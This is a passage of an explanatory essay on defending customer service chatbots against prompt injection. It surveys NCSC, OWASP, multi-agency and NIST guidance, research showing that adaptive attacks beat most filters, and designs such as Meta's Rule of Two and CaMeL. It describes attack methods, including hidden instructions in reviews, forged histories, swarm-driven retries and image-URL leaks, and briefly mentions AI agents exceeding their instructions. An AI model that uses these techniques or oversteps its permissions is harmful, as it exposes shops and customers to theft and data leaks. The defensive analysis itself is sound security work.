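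None of this advice is binding by itself. It consists of a blog post, lists from a non-profit foundation, and guidance that governments have asked companies to follow voluntarily. A company can make parts of it binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract. A court might also consider it when judging whether a company took reasonable care.

### Why prompt injection differs from SQL injection

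David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes the argument most clearly in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. The NCSC is the government agency that advises British organisations on computer security.

Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the database command apart from the data, so that the database can't mistake one for the other. David C has noticed that many security specialists expect prompt injection to have a similar remedy. He thinks this is a dangerous mistake, for roughly these reasons:

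1. An application puts its developer's instructions and text from strangers into a single prompt.
2. The model processes all of it in the same way, by predicting the next token. It has no built-in boundary between instructions and data.
3. Developers can try to detect attacks, mark which text is data, or train the model to give priority to genuine instructions. This makes attacks less likely to succeed, but it may never rule them out, because the underlying technology still doesn't separate the two.
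4. If the model can use tools, a successful attacker can do whatever those tools allow.
5. Developers should therefore limit the system's actions with ordinary software that doesn't rely on the model's judgement. If the remaining risk is still too high, the task may not suit a language model.

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by adding the missing check. Since they can't make a model impossible to confuse, they can put the check in the software around it instead. Meta promised this kind of fix after the Instagram thefts.

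The third step is the most open to dispute. It doesn't follow from the second, because a model might learn a boundary that nobody built into it. David C writes only that there is "a good chance" that developers will never fully prevent prompt injection.

David C's comparison with SQL injection also shows that having a remedy isn't enough to stop attacks. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, he writes, and became rare in websites only after a decade of leaks. They still happen, and CodeWall says its agent used one against McKinsey's AI assistant. David C fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection.

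### Whether better training could solve the problem

Someone who expects training to solve the problem could reply that models have learned many distinctions nobody programmed, such as the difference between making a threat and quoting one. Training can evidently teach them something about whose instructions to follow. OpenAI made one of its models more robust by training it on the ranking of roles, and in the Santa Barbara team's simulated shop, some suppliers' models resisted ordinary user messages far better than others. None of these models has a built-in boundary, yet they fail at different rates, so the lack of one doesn't determine how often a model fails.

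The reply also holds if the model is imperfect. Companies already let staff handle refunds, even though fraudsters sometimes trick those staff. If a model were tricked less often than a trained employee, it would seem odd to reject it because nobody could prove that it would never be tricked.

This is a good reason to choose a well-trained model, but the chatbot's tools still need limits. An AI agent can make far more attempts than a telephone swindler, so even a small chance of success per attempt may be enough. Test scores may also be too optimistic, since they mostly measure resistance to attacks that researchers had already thought of.

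A programmer can see that a parameterised query is safe by reading it, but can only judge a trained model by testing it. The test results may no longer apply once the supplier releases a new version.

Training also can't give the model missing facts, such as whether a password reset request comes from a thief or the account's owner. The two sides' disagreement therefore matters most for small risks. A shop might reasonably rely on a well-trained model to hand out £5 vouchers, up to a daily limit, but not to decide who owns an account.

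### OWASP's two lists

In August, the non-profit foundation OWASP published its latest list of risks for applications built on language models, based partly on research into thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is first, as it was in 2025, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a system more tools, permissions or freedom to act than it needs.

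Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection ranked first among LLM risks despite relatively few recorded incidents. The ranking reflects what practitioners consider dangerous, so it alone is weak evidence that attackers often use prompt injection against customer service chatbots. However, the number of recorded incidents may be too low, because a successful injection can look like an ordinary conversation.

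*OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide to the list by the security vendor HackerDNA, reports that excessive agency has moved up the ranking, while improper output handling has fallen from fifth place to tenth. It quotes the project's leaders as advising developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when somebody fools the model. Improper output handling is still relevant to that design because it includes cases where software acts on a model's output without checking it.

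OWASP (2025) released its other list, which covers AI agents, in December 2025. OWASP wrote the entries in response to incidents, including some in which hidden prompts made AI assistants leak data. Several entries concern isolation. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises one as running unsafe code without proper isolation or review, which fits the Dialogflow CX flaw. Another concerns agents that misuse or leak access they have inherited.

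The list also introduces a principle called least agency, which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* explains as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, limited tasks. This differs slightly from least privilege. For example, a shop's chatbot might need permission to issue refunds, but the shop could still require an employee to approve any refund above £50.

Such lists help a company notice risks it has overlooked, but they don't define how much protection is enough. Two shops could both say they had dealt with excessive agency, even if one let its chatbot refund £20 and the other £2,000.

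### The joint guidance from six agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives more detailed advice on isolation. The agency wrote it with the NCSC, CISA, another US agency and the cyber security centres of Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The guidance covers systems in which a language model plans and acts with tools. A chatbot that can reset passwords fits this description fairly well, but one that only answers questions from a set of documents may not.

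One of the agencies' invented examples involves a system similar to a customer service chatbot. An organisation uses an AI system to sort support tickets and look up account information. It adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing what the component can access, and checks permissions only when the system starts. An attacker takes over the component. The system still relies on the old permission checks, so the attacker can use sensitive account management functions. The system is not isolated from the agents that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker reaches those too.

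Any one of several precautions would have reduced the damage. If the software had checked each request, the attacker could not have changed accounts despite controlling the component. Proper separation would have stopped the attacker from reaching refunds even without that check.

The agencies also recommend using such systems only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Meta's assistant would hardly have met this standard, since it reset passwords for people who had not logged in. Even an order lookup can reveal a home address, so a strict reading would exclude much of what customer service chatbots already do. The agencies don't define "low-risk", but they tell organisations to classify actions by their possible impact, likelihood and how easily someone can reverse them. On that basis, a small refund is less worrying than a change to the email address that controls an account.

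Neither the agencies nor David C give figures for how many companies follow their advice.

### Five things to keep apart

A recommendation is testable if two people could make the same check and agree on the result. The table gives some of the agencies' more specific recommendations for five kinds of separation. The tests in the last column are illustrations, not part of the guidance.

| What to keep apart | What the agencies recommend | A possible test |
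|---|---|---|
| One customer's session from another's | Check identity and permission for each request. | Log in as one customer and request another's order, with and without the chatbot. The server should refuse both times. |
| One chatbot from another | Give each its own identity and keys, and put high-risk ones in separate domains. | Use one chatbot's key to call a tool reserved for another. The call should fail. |
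| The chatbot from internal systems | Grant the minimum privileges, use credentials that expire when the job is done, and prevent changes to logs. | Use the chatbot's own account to alter a log entry. The system should refuse. |
| The chatbot from the internet | Require a person's approval where mistakes are costly, for example before outbound network access. | Make the chatbot's code contact a test server. Nothing should arrive without approval. |
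| The deploying company from its suppliers | Allow only approved tools and versions, and keep a register of outside components. | Add an unapproved tool to a test system. The chatbot should be unable to use it. |

The advice on sessions is fairly easy to apply when customers log in. The agencies give the example of a calendar program that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. David C recommends a related rule, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. A chatbot that reads an anonymous visitor's message should have only an anonymous visitor's privileges, even if the visitor claims to be the manager.

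The rule is less clear when a logged-in customer asks about a kettle and the chatbot reads a stranger's review of it. If the model keeps the customer's privileges, the reviewer could misuse them by putting an instruction in the review. If the model drops to the reviewer's privileges, it can no longer look up the customer's order in the same conversation. David C doesn't discuss this case, but his example of emails from strangers suggests that the model should drop to the reviewer's privileges.

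Information can also pass between sessions through stored data. Aikido, summarising the OWASP list, warns that agents may reuse memory across sessions and tenants. If a chatbot stores a false refund policy that one visitor told it, it may repeat that policy to the next visitor. This can happen even if neither visitor sees the other's order, so a test of the order lookup wouldn't detect it. The tester would have to plant a harmless false statement in one session and look for it in another.

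The agencies are less precise about keeping chatbots apart, and don't specify whether a "domain" means a separate server, project or account. The insurer in the Dialogflow CX example could have believed it was following this advice even though its two chatbots' code ran in the same place. It is easier to check whether each chatbot has its own keys, but separate keys wouldn't have prevented that attack either.

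Proof of identity also has limited value when the chatbots are supposed to communicate. The agencies recommend authenticating all messages between agents, but the ServiceNow agents that copied a confidential ticket were both genuine. The agencies' recommendation on delegation fits that case better. Under it, agents may not delegate tasks without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and the system records who granted it. An auditor could check compliance by looking for a delegation without such a record.

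The advice on internal systems is specific about credentials and logs, but "minimum" privilege needs interpretation. A shop can justify giving its chatbot access to old support cases on the grounds that they improve its answers. The company has to decide which records each task needs before anyone can test whether the limit works. One useful rule from the agencies is that designers or operators decide when a person must approve an action. If the model decided, an attacker could try to persuade it that no approval was necessary.

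The agencies' advice is least detailed on internet access. They mention outbound network access mainly as an example of something a person should approve. This might work for a system that rarely needs a new connection, but with a busy chatbot, either customers would be kept waiting or supervisors would get used to approving requests without reading them. The agencies also mention restricted interfaces and sandboxes (closed environments for running programs), but they don't say which outside connections should remain. Blocking connections wouldn't stop every leak because, as the agencies acknowledge, an attacker can also send data out through a permitted tool.

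For text from the internet, the agencies say the model should consider how trustworthy each source is when it makes decisions. If David C is right, this is a weak safeguard, because hostile text can mislead the model about where it came from. The agencies also suggest using a second AI agent to check new tasks against company policy. This may catch some attacks, but an attacker may be able to deceive the second agent in the same way.

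The agencies' advice on suppliers is mostly about choosing trustworthy components. They recommend a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that helps a company find out whether it uses one with a known flaw. Such a list would have done little for Drift's customers, who knew they were using Drift and had received a genuine product. Narrow permissions and short-lived credentials would have protected them better, and the agencies recommend both, although not specifically for suppliers. They don't specify how a supplier should separate different customers' tokens, or how soon it should report a theft.

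### NIST's unfinished work

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose security guidance many companies use, was still developing its advice on AI agents at the end of 2026. At the start of the year, its *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* invited comments, due by 9 March, to inform voluntary guidelines. In February, NIST started a broader programme on standards for agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026).

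The work most relevant to isolation began with NIST's proposal *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which concerns how a system can establish which agent is acting, for whom, and with what permission. NIST received more than 600 responses and then published ten design principles on 27 October, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST calls AI "super intelligence" in its newer documents because a September executive order requires federal agencies to use that term.

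Under these principles, each agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever started it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable. The agent can't alter the record of its actions, and the system keeps the agent's permissions separate from its decisions about what to try. NIST also states that "guardrails alone are insufficient", as the NCSC also argues. To stop a confused deputy, NIST recommends combining measures such as least privilege and access decisions that follow fixed rules.

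Some of this guidance could become testable, but NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations, followed by a practical guide. In an earlier post in the same series, NIST wrote that many of the faults it wants to prevent have troubled identity management for decades. ServiceNow's shared secret fits that description.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to update its main guide to responding to security incidents, and may add a section on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions by AI. People at a NIST workshop had asked for clear responsibilities between companies and their vendors. Such rules might resolve some of the questions about suppliers that the joint guidance leaves open.

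### Outside agents as visitors

Most of this guidance covers how a company can control its own agents, with little about agents that other people send to its chatbot. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, NIST's identity project does not aim to manage outside agents from untrusted sources, although later stages may. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* adds that the proposal excludes systems that consist only of a language model or only retrieve documents for one. A simple chatbot that answers common questions is therefore outside the project.

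The six agencies recommend keeping a register of trusted agents and refusing access to any agent that isn't on it. This makes sense for a company's internal systems, but on a public chat page it would turn away a customer's agent with a legitimate question about a parcel, while a hostile agent could pose as a human visitor.

A shared system of identities could still help honest visitors. A customer's agent might present a credential showing that she had allowed it to track her parcels for a day but not to change her address. The shop could then answer the agent without needing her password. But an attacker's agent would not present one, so the shop would still need safe limits for unidentified visitors.

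In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published advice on AI agents that exceed their instructions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for dealing with incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI. These are mainly for the developers of such agents, not the companies whose systems the agents enter. Developers that follow them may contain their agents sooner, which also benefits those companies, but the practices offer little on how a company like WorkOS could protect its customer records.

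In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects to this gap. He counts roughly 30 incidents that four AI developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which he says reached an outside party. He has an interest in the problem because his company sells security services, but his point about the intended readers is sound. He also criticises the practices for leaving access tokens and other credentials out of the layers that developers should monitor.

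He recommends that companies keep their own records where an agent can't change them, and check the agent's account of its actions. They should also keep these records long enough to check incidents that are disclosed late. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare intrusion 84 days after it happened. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no record of the intrusion to compare with OpenAI's account.

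## Designing a chatbot that stays contained when it is manipulated

A company would need fewer limits on its chatbot's tools if it could block manipulative text before the model read it, or buy a model that ignored such text. Developers have built many defences of both kinds, and most reported that hardly any attacks got through. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested twelve of these defences against attackers who could change their approach after each failure.

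### Defences that worked until the attacker adapted

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, chose defences that work in four ways:

- Some add instructions. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text.
- Some train the model on examples of attacks, as MetaSecAlign does.
- Some use a filter, a separate model that checks text and blocks anything suspicious. PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are examples.
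- Some set a hidden test. MELON runs the model again with a different request and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls, since these probably came from the data and not from the user.

Developers had mostly tested such defences with fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead used a loop that based new attacks on the best earlier ones. In the version they used most against agents with tools, one language model wrote the attacks and another scored them, for up to 800 attempts. The team also held a competition for human attackers, with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants.

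The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which the attacker hides instructions in the data.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adapted attack succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
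| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |

The other five defences, which the team tested in different ways, also failed. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that 2% of attacks succeeded, but the adapted attack succeeded 96% of the time. With Llama 3.3 as the model, the loop beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacking model had not been told that MELON was in use. When the attacking model was given a description of MELON, it wrote instructions that took effect only in the first of MELON's two runs, and it succeeded 95% of the time.

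These attackers had advantages that a shop's visitors usually lack, such as seeing the filter's confidence score. They also needed several attempts. With Gemini, the median successful attack took 13 to 46, depending on the defence, so a limit of ten would have stopped at least half of the successful attacks. The filters that resisted best also disrupted ordinary work the most. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

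Newer models are much harder to manipulate with known attacks, but adapted attacks still work. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) gave 16 cooperating AI agents up to 320 attempts to make a model call an unrelated tool. The agents shared notes and could look up one another's best results. When Gemini 4 Argon was both the attacker and the target, the target resisted every attempt in 66 of 100 scenarios. None of the other six targets, which included Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, did so in more than ten. When older Gemini models attacked Argon, it resisted nearly everything in the first 150 attempts, so a target's resistance depends partly on which model is attacking it.

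The danger to a real product may be smaller than in the experiment. Most of the unrelated tool calls were harmless, and a model might refuse a harmful one. The team had also switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini. In a smaller test with those defences on, a weaker attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

Filters disrupt ordinary tasks and miss some adapted attacks with newer models, as they do with older ones. In *AutoDojo* (2026), PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro but cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Adapted attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attack had with no filter.

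False alarms are a major drawback of screening messages for injections. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models on detecting injections in web pages. GPT-6 Astra scored best overall but wrongly flagged about one harmless page in seven. A small model they trained for the task wrongly flagged between 1% and 7%, depending on the page's format. The rates would differ for customers' messages, but even at a false alarm rate of 1%, a shop with 1,000 honest conversations a day would turn away ten customers.

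### Meta's Rule of Two

If some manipulation will always get through, the designer has to decide what a manipulated chatbot can reach. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick way to check this. It lists three properties, and an agent working without supervision should have at most two of them in any one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
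- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

The reasoning is that an attacker needs all three properties to steal data through an injection. The attacker's text has to reach the agent, the agent has to have access to data worth taking, and there has to be a way to send that data out. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the system must have another reliable way to validate them.

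One of Meta's examples is a public travel assistant that reads web pages (A) and has access to the user's private details (B). To limit its ability to take actions or send data out (C), the assistant asks the user to confirm every booking or payment. It also opens only web addresses from trusted sources, not ones it has put together itself, because an address can carry private data to the site's owner.

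A customer service chatbot needs safeguards that protect both the customer and the company. The confirmation protects a traveller from a hostile web page, but a hostile traveller can still talk the assistant into a price and then confirm the booking.

By this test, the assistant that Meta later gave Instagram users had all three properties. Checking the email address would have been the kind of validation the rule requires, but that check was missing.

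Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and other ordinary precautions. It doesn't prevent wrong answers, and it fails if people approve warnings without reading them. Meta reports no tests of how much the rule reduces successful attacks.

### Six patterns and a furniture shop

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a similar principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way of triggering an action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs:

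- Action selector: the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as linking to the customer's last order, and never sees the results.
- Plan-then-execute: the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. Hostile data might change the text of an email but can't add another email to the plan.
- Map-reduce: a separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Software or another model then combines the answers.
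- Dual LLM: one model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while another reads the text but has no tools.
- Code-then-execute: the model writes a short program that calls the tools and passes untrusted text to models without tools.
- Context minimisation: the system turns the user's message into a request, then deletes the message so that it can't influence the answer.

Their customer service example is a furniture shop whose chatbot answers questions, files returns and cancels orders. They consider the shop's own documents fairly safe if they contain no product reviews. To stop customers from accessing one another's orders, the shop can require a login before any action or restrict each session to one customer's data.

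The remaining risk is the customer's own messages. An attacker might trick a customer into pasting in hostile text that makes the chatbot look up the customer's details and put them in a link to the attacker's website. Or a customer might get the chatbot to say something embarrassing and publish a screenshot.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare three designs for a furniture shop's chatbot. In one, a classifier rejects messages unrelated to furniture, but an attacker can get an unrelated request past it by including a question about sofas in the same message. Another design, the action selector, is stricter. It accepts only messages that resemble a request on an approved list, so it also blocks reasonable questions that nobody anticipated.

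Context minimisation lets the model write the answer, but only from a query derived from the customer's message and the result of that query. In one example, a customer asks for a quote on a new car, explained in simple words, and tries to talk the chatbot into a large discount. The system turns the message into a search for current offers and then deletes the message, so the model that writes the reply never receives the demand for a discount. It also never receives the preference for simple words, unless the query has a field for it.

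They judge these designs by reasoning rather than experiment. They also treat off-topic answers as the shop's largest problem. That seems right only if the restrictions on orders and accounts work, because the Instagram thefts did far more harm than off-topic answers such as rude poems.

### How CaMeL separates planning from untrusted data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, develops the dual LLM design and has the most published measurements of the methods here. Suppose a customer of an online marketplace writes, "Email me a summary of what the seller said about my broken lamp." Following the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL would handle this roughly as follows:

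1. A planning model sees the customer's request but not the seller's message. It writes a short program that fetches the message, summarises it and emails the summary to the customer.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the seller's message and writes the summary.
4. The interpreter stores the summary with a label that records where it came from.
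5. Before sending the email, the interpreter applies a fixed rule to the labels. For example, a seller's text may appear in the email but may not supply the recipient's address.

If the seller's message contains an instruction to send the customer's order history to a stranger, the second model may try to follow it and write a useless summary. But the program has no step that fetches the order history, and the second model can't add one.

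The labels also help prevent leaks through permitted channels. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a plausible email that contains private data. A rule that checks where the data came from can block that email and allow others.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models in multi-agent systems. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. In a separate set of professional tasks, it lowered the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. The team used fixed attacks and left out the rules in step 5.

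Those rules can stop a system from completing many of its tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching them on halved the number of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence, 7.5% with a filter called PromptArmor and 2.5% with CaMeL. But the system completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor and only 27.5% with CaMeL. The percentages suggest about 40 test cases, so the two defences may have differed by only two successful attacks. A shop might well prefer PromptArmor on these figures, although an attacker who adapted to it could succeed more often.

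CaMeL can also fail where one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read job applications from a database, a second summarised them and a third sent the summary to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the database did not affect the first two agents, but the third received the summary as part of its instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. In their tests, every successful attack on CaMeL passed from one agent to another in this way. When they made the agents pass instructions and data separately, no attack succeeded.

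Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL misses a subtler leak, in which a program reveals a secret by leaving a value unchanged. For example, a program might change a value only when a customer's balance is low. CaMeL labels the value if the program changes it but not otherwise, so an unchanged value can reveal that the balance is high without carrying a warning label.

The more basic limitation for a shop is that CaMeL treats the user's request as trustworthy. This suits an assistant that works for its user, but a shop's chatbot works for the shop, and the customer may be the attacker. CaMeL could protect customers from malicious instructions in a review, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest customer from asking for an undeserved refund.

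Rules on tool calls can help against both, even without the rest of CaMeL. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which enforces permission rules outside the model. A standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time, and an attack adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. The adapted attack was a single handwritten design, and the contrast with defences inside the model is, in the paper's words, "suggestive, not conclusive".

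### A shop chatbot with limited powers

Suppose a kitchenware shop wants a chatbot that answers questions, looks up orders and gives small refunds. The settings below apply the methods above and the official guidance on isolation. The figures are examples, and a shop that sells more expensive goods, such as pianos, would choose different ones.

| Part of the design | Setting |
|---|---|
| Permissions | Anonymous visitors can only ask questions. Customers who log in can also look up orders and request refunds. No tool changes a password, email address or delivery address. |
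| Session binding | The shop's server stores the conversation and takes the customer's identity from the login. The order lookup has no field for choosing another customer. |
| Refunds | The refund server pays at most £20 per order, once per customer in 90 days, and £500 a day in total. The money goes back to the original card. Staff handle all other refunds. |
| Reviews | A separate model without tools reads each review on its own and fills in a fixed form. Ordinary software counts the answers. |
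| Outbound network access | The chatbot's servers can reach only the order database, the refund server and the model's supplier. |
| Access tokens | Each token works for one customer and one tool, and expires after ten minutes. |
| Attempt limits | After three refused refund requests, an order goes to staff, however many chats the customer opens. Anonymous visitors share a daily spending limit. |
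| Logs | A separate system records every tool request, the customer, the result and the reason for any refusal. The chatbot can't alter these records. |

A logged-in session has all three properties in Meta's rule, so the refund server has to validate the model's requests. The model decides only whether a complaint about a broken mug sounds reasonable, then sends the order number and an amount. The server checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that the mug arrived within the last 30 days and that the refund is within the limits.

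The server has to check the limits and record the refund in a single step. If it recorded refunds a second later, an AI agent could open 20 chats at once and collect 20 refunds before the first one counted toward the limits.

The ten-minute tokens are a precaution against a theft like the one at Drift. The shop's server issues them after checking the customer's login. Thieves who copied the chatbot platform's stored tokens would get only those of customers who had been chatting in the last ten minutes. This works only if the platform has no long-lasting key for requesting new tokens, because the thieves would take that key instead.

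Someone who wants free computer code can use up the day's spending allowance for anonymous visitors, and other visitors then get no answers. The shop can at least keep a separate allowance for customers who have logged in.

### Testing the shop against three attackers

The first attacker sends a forged conversation history in which a manager has approved a £500 refund. The server ignores it and uses its own copy of the conversation. The attacker then makes the same claim in an ordinary message. A model trained to rank instructions by role should reject the claim, but if it requests the £500 anyway, the refund server refuses. The attacker can still get the chatbot to reveal its system prompt, write code at the shop's expense or insult the shop. Text like this is all they can get without logging in, but if they are logged in and have a recent order of their own, they can also get £20.

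The second attacker posts a kettle review with a hidden instruction to send the next customer's order history to an outside address. The model that reads the review can't see any customer's conversation and has no tools. It can only fill in a form with answers to questions such as whether the kettle leaks. At worst, the review adds one false answer to the count. A hundred fake reviews could make a good kettle look bad, but they would also mislead people who read the reviews directly.

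This protection makes the chatbot less useful. If a customer asks whether reviewers found the kettle easy to use left-handed and the form has no such question, the chatbot can't answer. A free-text summary would solve that, but it could also pass the hostile instruction to the main model. Other people's text can also arrive in less obvious ways, such as in a gift message on an order, so the order lookup should leave those messages out.

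The third attacker is an AI agent that opens thousands of chats and rewords its requests after each refusal. It still can't get a stranger's order, because the lookup gives the model no way to request one.

Refunds are different because the model's judgement matters. If the agent persuades the model every time, each customer account yields £20 every 90 days. With 175 accounts, each with a genuine recent order, the agent could collect £500 a day for a week, or £3,500 in total. A better model would probably reduce this loss, but the shop knows the maximum even if the model approves every request. The agent could also use up the £500 daily limit early each morning, leaving honest customers with broken mugs to wait for staff.

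If the agent logs in with a customer's stolen password, the server will treat it as that customer. The agent can then read the customer's address and past orders, although any refund goes to the customer's card. Only a stronger login, such as one that requires a second factor, would prevent this.

All of this assumes that the surrounding software works. A platform flaw like the one in Dialogflow CX could let an attacker read conversations or put false messages in the chat window. The refund limits should still hold in that case, provided they are on a server that the platform can't change.

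### Treating replies as untrusted

A manipulated chatbot can also do harm through its replies, because a browser may run part of a reply as code. In 2025, Cybernews reported this kind of flaw, known as cross-site scripting, in the customer service chatbot of Yellow.ai, which supplies chatbots to businesses such as Sony and Domino's. The chatbot wrote web page code on request, and the page that displayed the reply ran it.

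The researchers described how an attacker could use the flaw against Yellow.ai's staff. The attacker gets the chatbot to write a reply containing malicious code, which the system saves in the conversation history. The attacker then asks to speak to a human. When an employee opens the conversation, their browser runs the code and sends the attacker the session cookie that keeps the employee logged in. The attacker can then use the support system as that employee, which may give access to many customers' data.

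Yellow.ai replied that the flaw affected only an experimental test widget, separate from its customers' chatbots. It also said the researchers had reached only their own session cookies and that nobody had compromised an employee's account. Cybernews wrote that it didn't know whether Yellow.ai's clients had the same chatbot. The test therefore shows that a chatbot's reply could run as code and expose a cookie. Taking over an employee's session is a plausible next step, but nobody demonstrated it.

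Yellow.ai fixed the flaw by making the page display malicious code from the chatbot as ordinary text instead of running it. The chatbot would still write such code if asked. The same researchers found a similar flaw in Lena, Lenovo's customer service chatbot. Lenovo acknowledged the flaw and protected its systems.

The kitchenware shop should therefore display replies as plain text, both in the customer's chat window and on its employees' screens. It should allow no images, and links only to a fixed list of its own pages. A browser fetches an image without waiting for a click, so an image address containing a customer's details would send those details to whoever runs the server at that address. Blocking outbound network access from the shop's servers wouldn't prevent this, because the request comes from the customer's computer.

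A second model that summarises chats for staff should treat the chatbot's sentences as untrusted text too, since a customer may have dictated them.

### Recognising visiting agents

The shop might want to know which of its visitors are AI agents, and whose. An agent can state its name in each request, but any other program can state the same name. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, uses signatures to make the claim checkable:

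1. The agent's operator creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other on its own website.
2. The agent's software uses the secret key to sign each request. The signature covers details such as the site the request is for and when the signature expires.
3. The shop's server fetches the published key and checks that the signature matches.
4. The shop then decides what this operator's agents may do.

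A valid signature proves that someone with the operator's secret key signed those details for that site. It covers the words of the message only if the operator includes a digest of them (a short code that changes if the text does). It also doesn't identify the customer or show that she gave permission. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the similar point that a valid credential of any kind may give access to a system without showing which actions its holder is allowed to take. The company therefore also has to verify on whose behalf an agent is acting.

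An agent needs to prove separately that it has a customer's permission. The shop can send the customer to its own login page to approve a token that lets this agent track her parcels. The agent presents the token with its signed requests, and the order lookup treats it like a login. The token doesn't cover refunds, so the refund server rejects any request made with it. ServiceNow's connections for outside agents accepted a user's email address instead of this second proof.

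Authentication should work in both directions. Before the customer's agent hands over a token, it needs to check that it is talking to the real shop. It can do this with the certificate that secures the shop's website. Otherwise, a fake shop could collect the token and use it at the real one, unless the real shop accepts the token only with the signature of the agent's operator.

Besides letting agents in, the shop can use signatures to set an attempt limit for each operator and to complain to the right company if an agent misbehaves. Signatures in its logs also help show who was responsible. But a missing signature proves little, because human visitors don't sign their messages and an agent working in a customer's browser may look just like the customer.

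A signature also doesn't show that an agent is being used honestly. Anyone can open an account with a well-known agent service and tell the agent to claim a refund for a mug that never broke. The signature on that claim will be valid, so the refund server should apply the same £20 limit to it.
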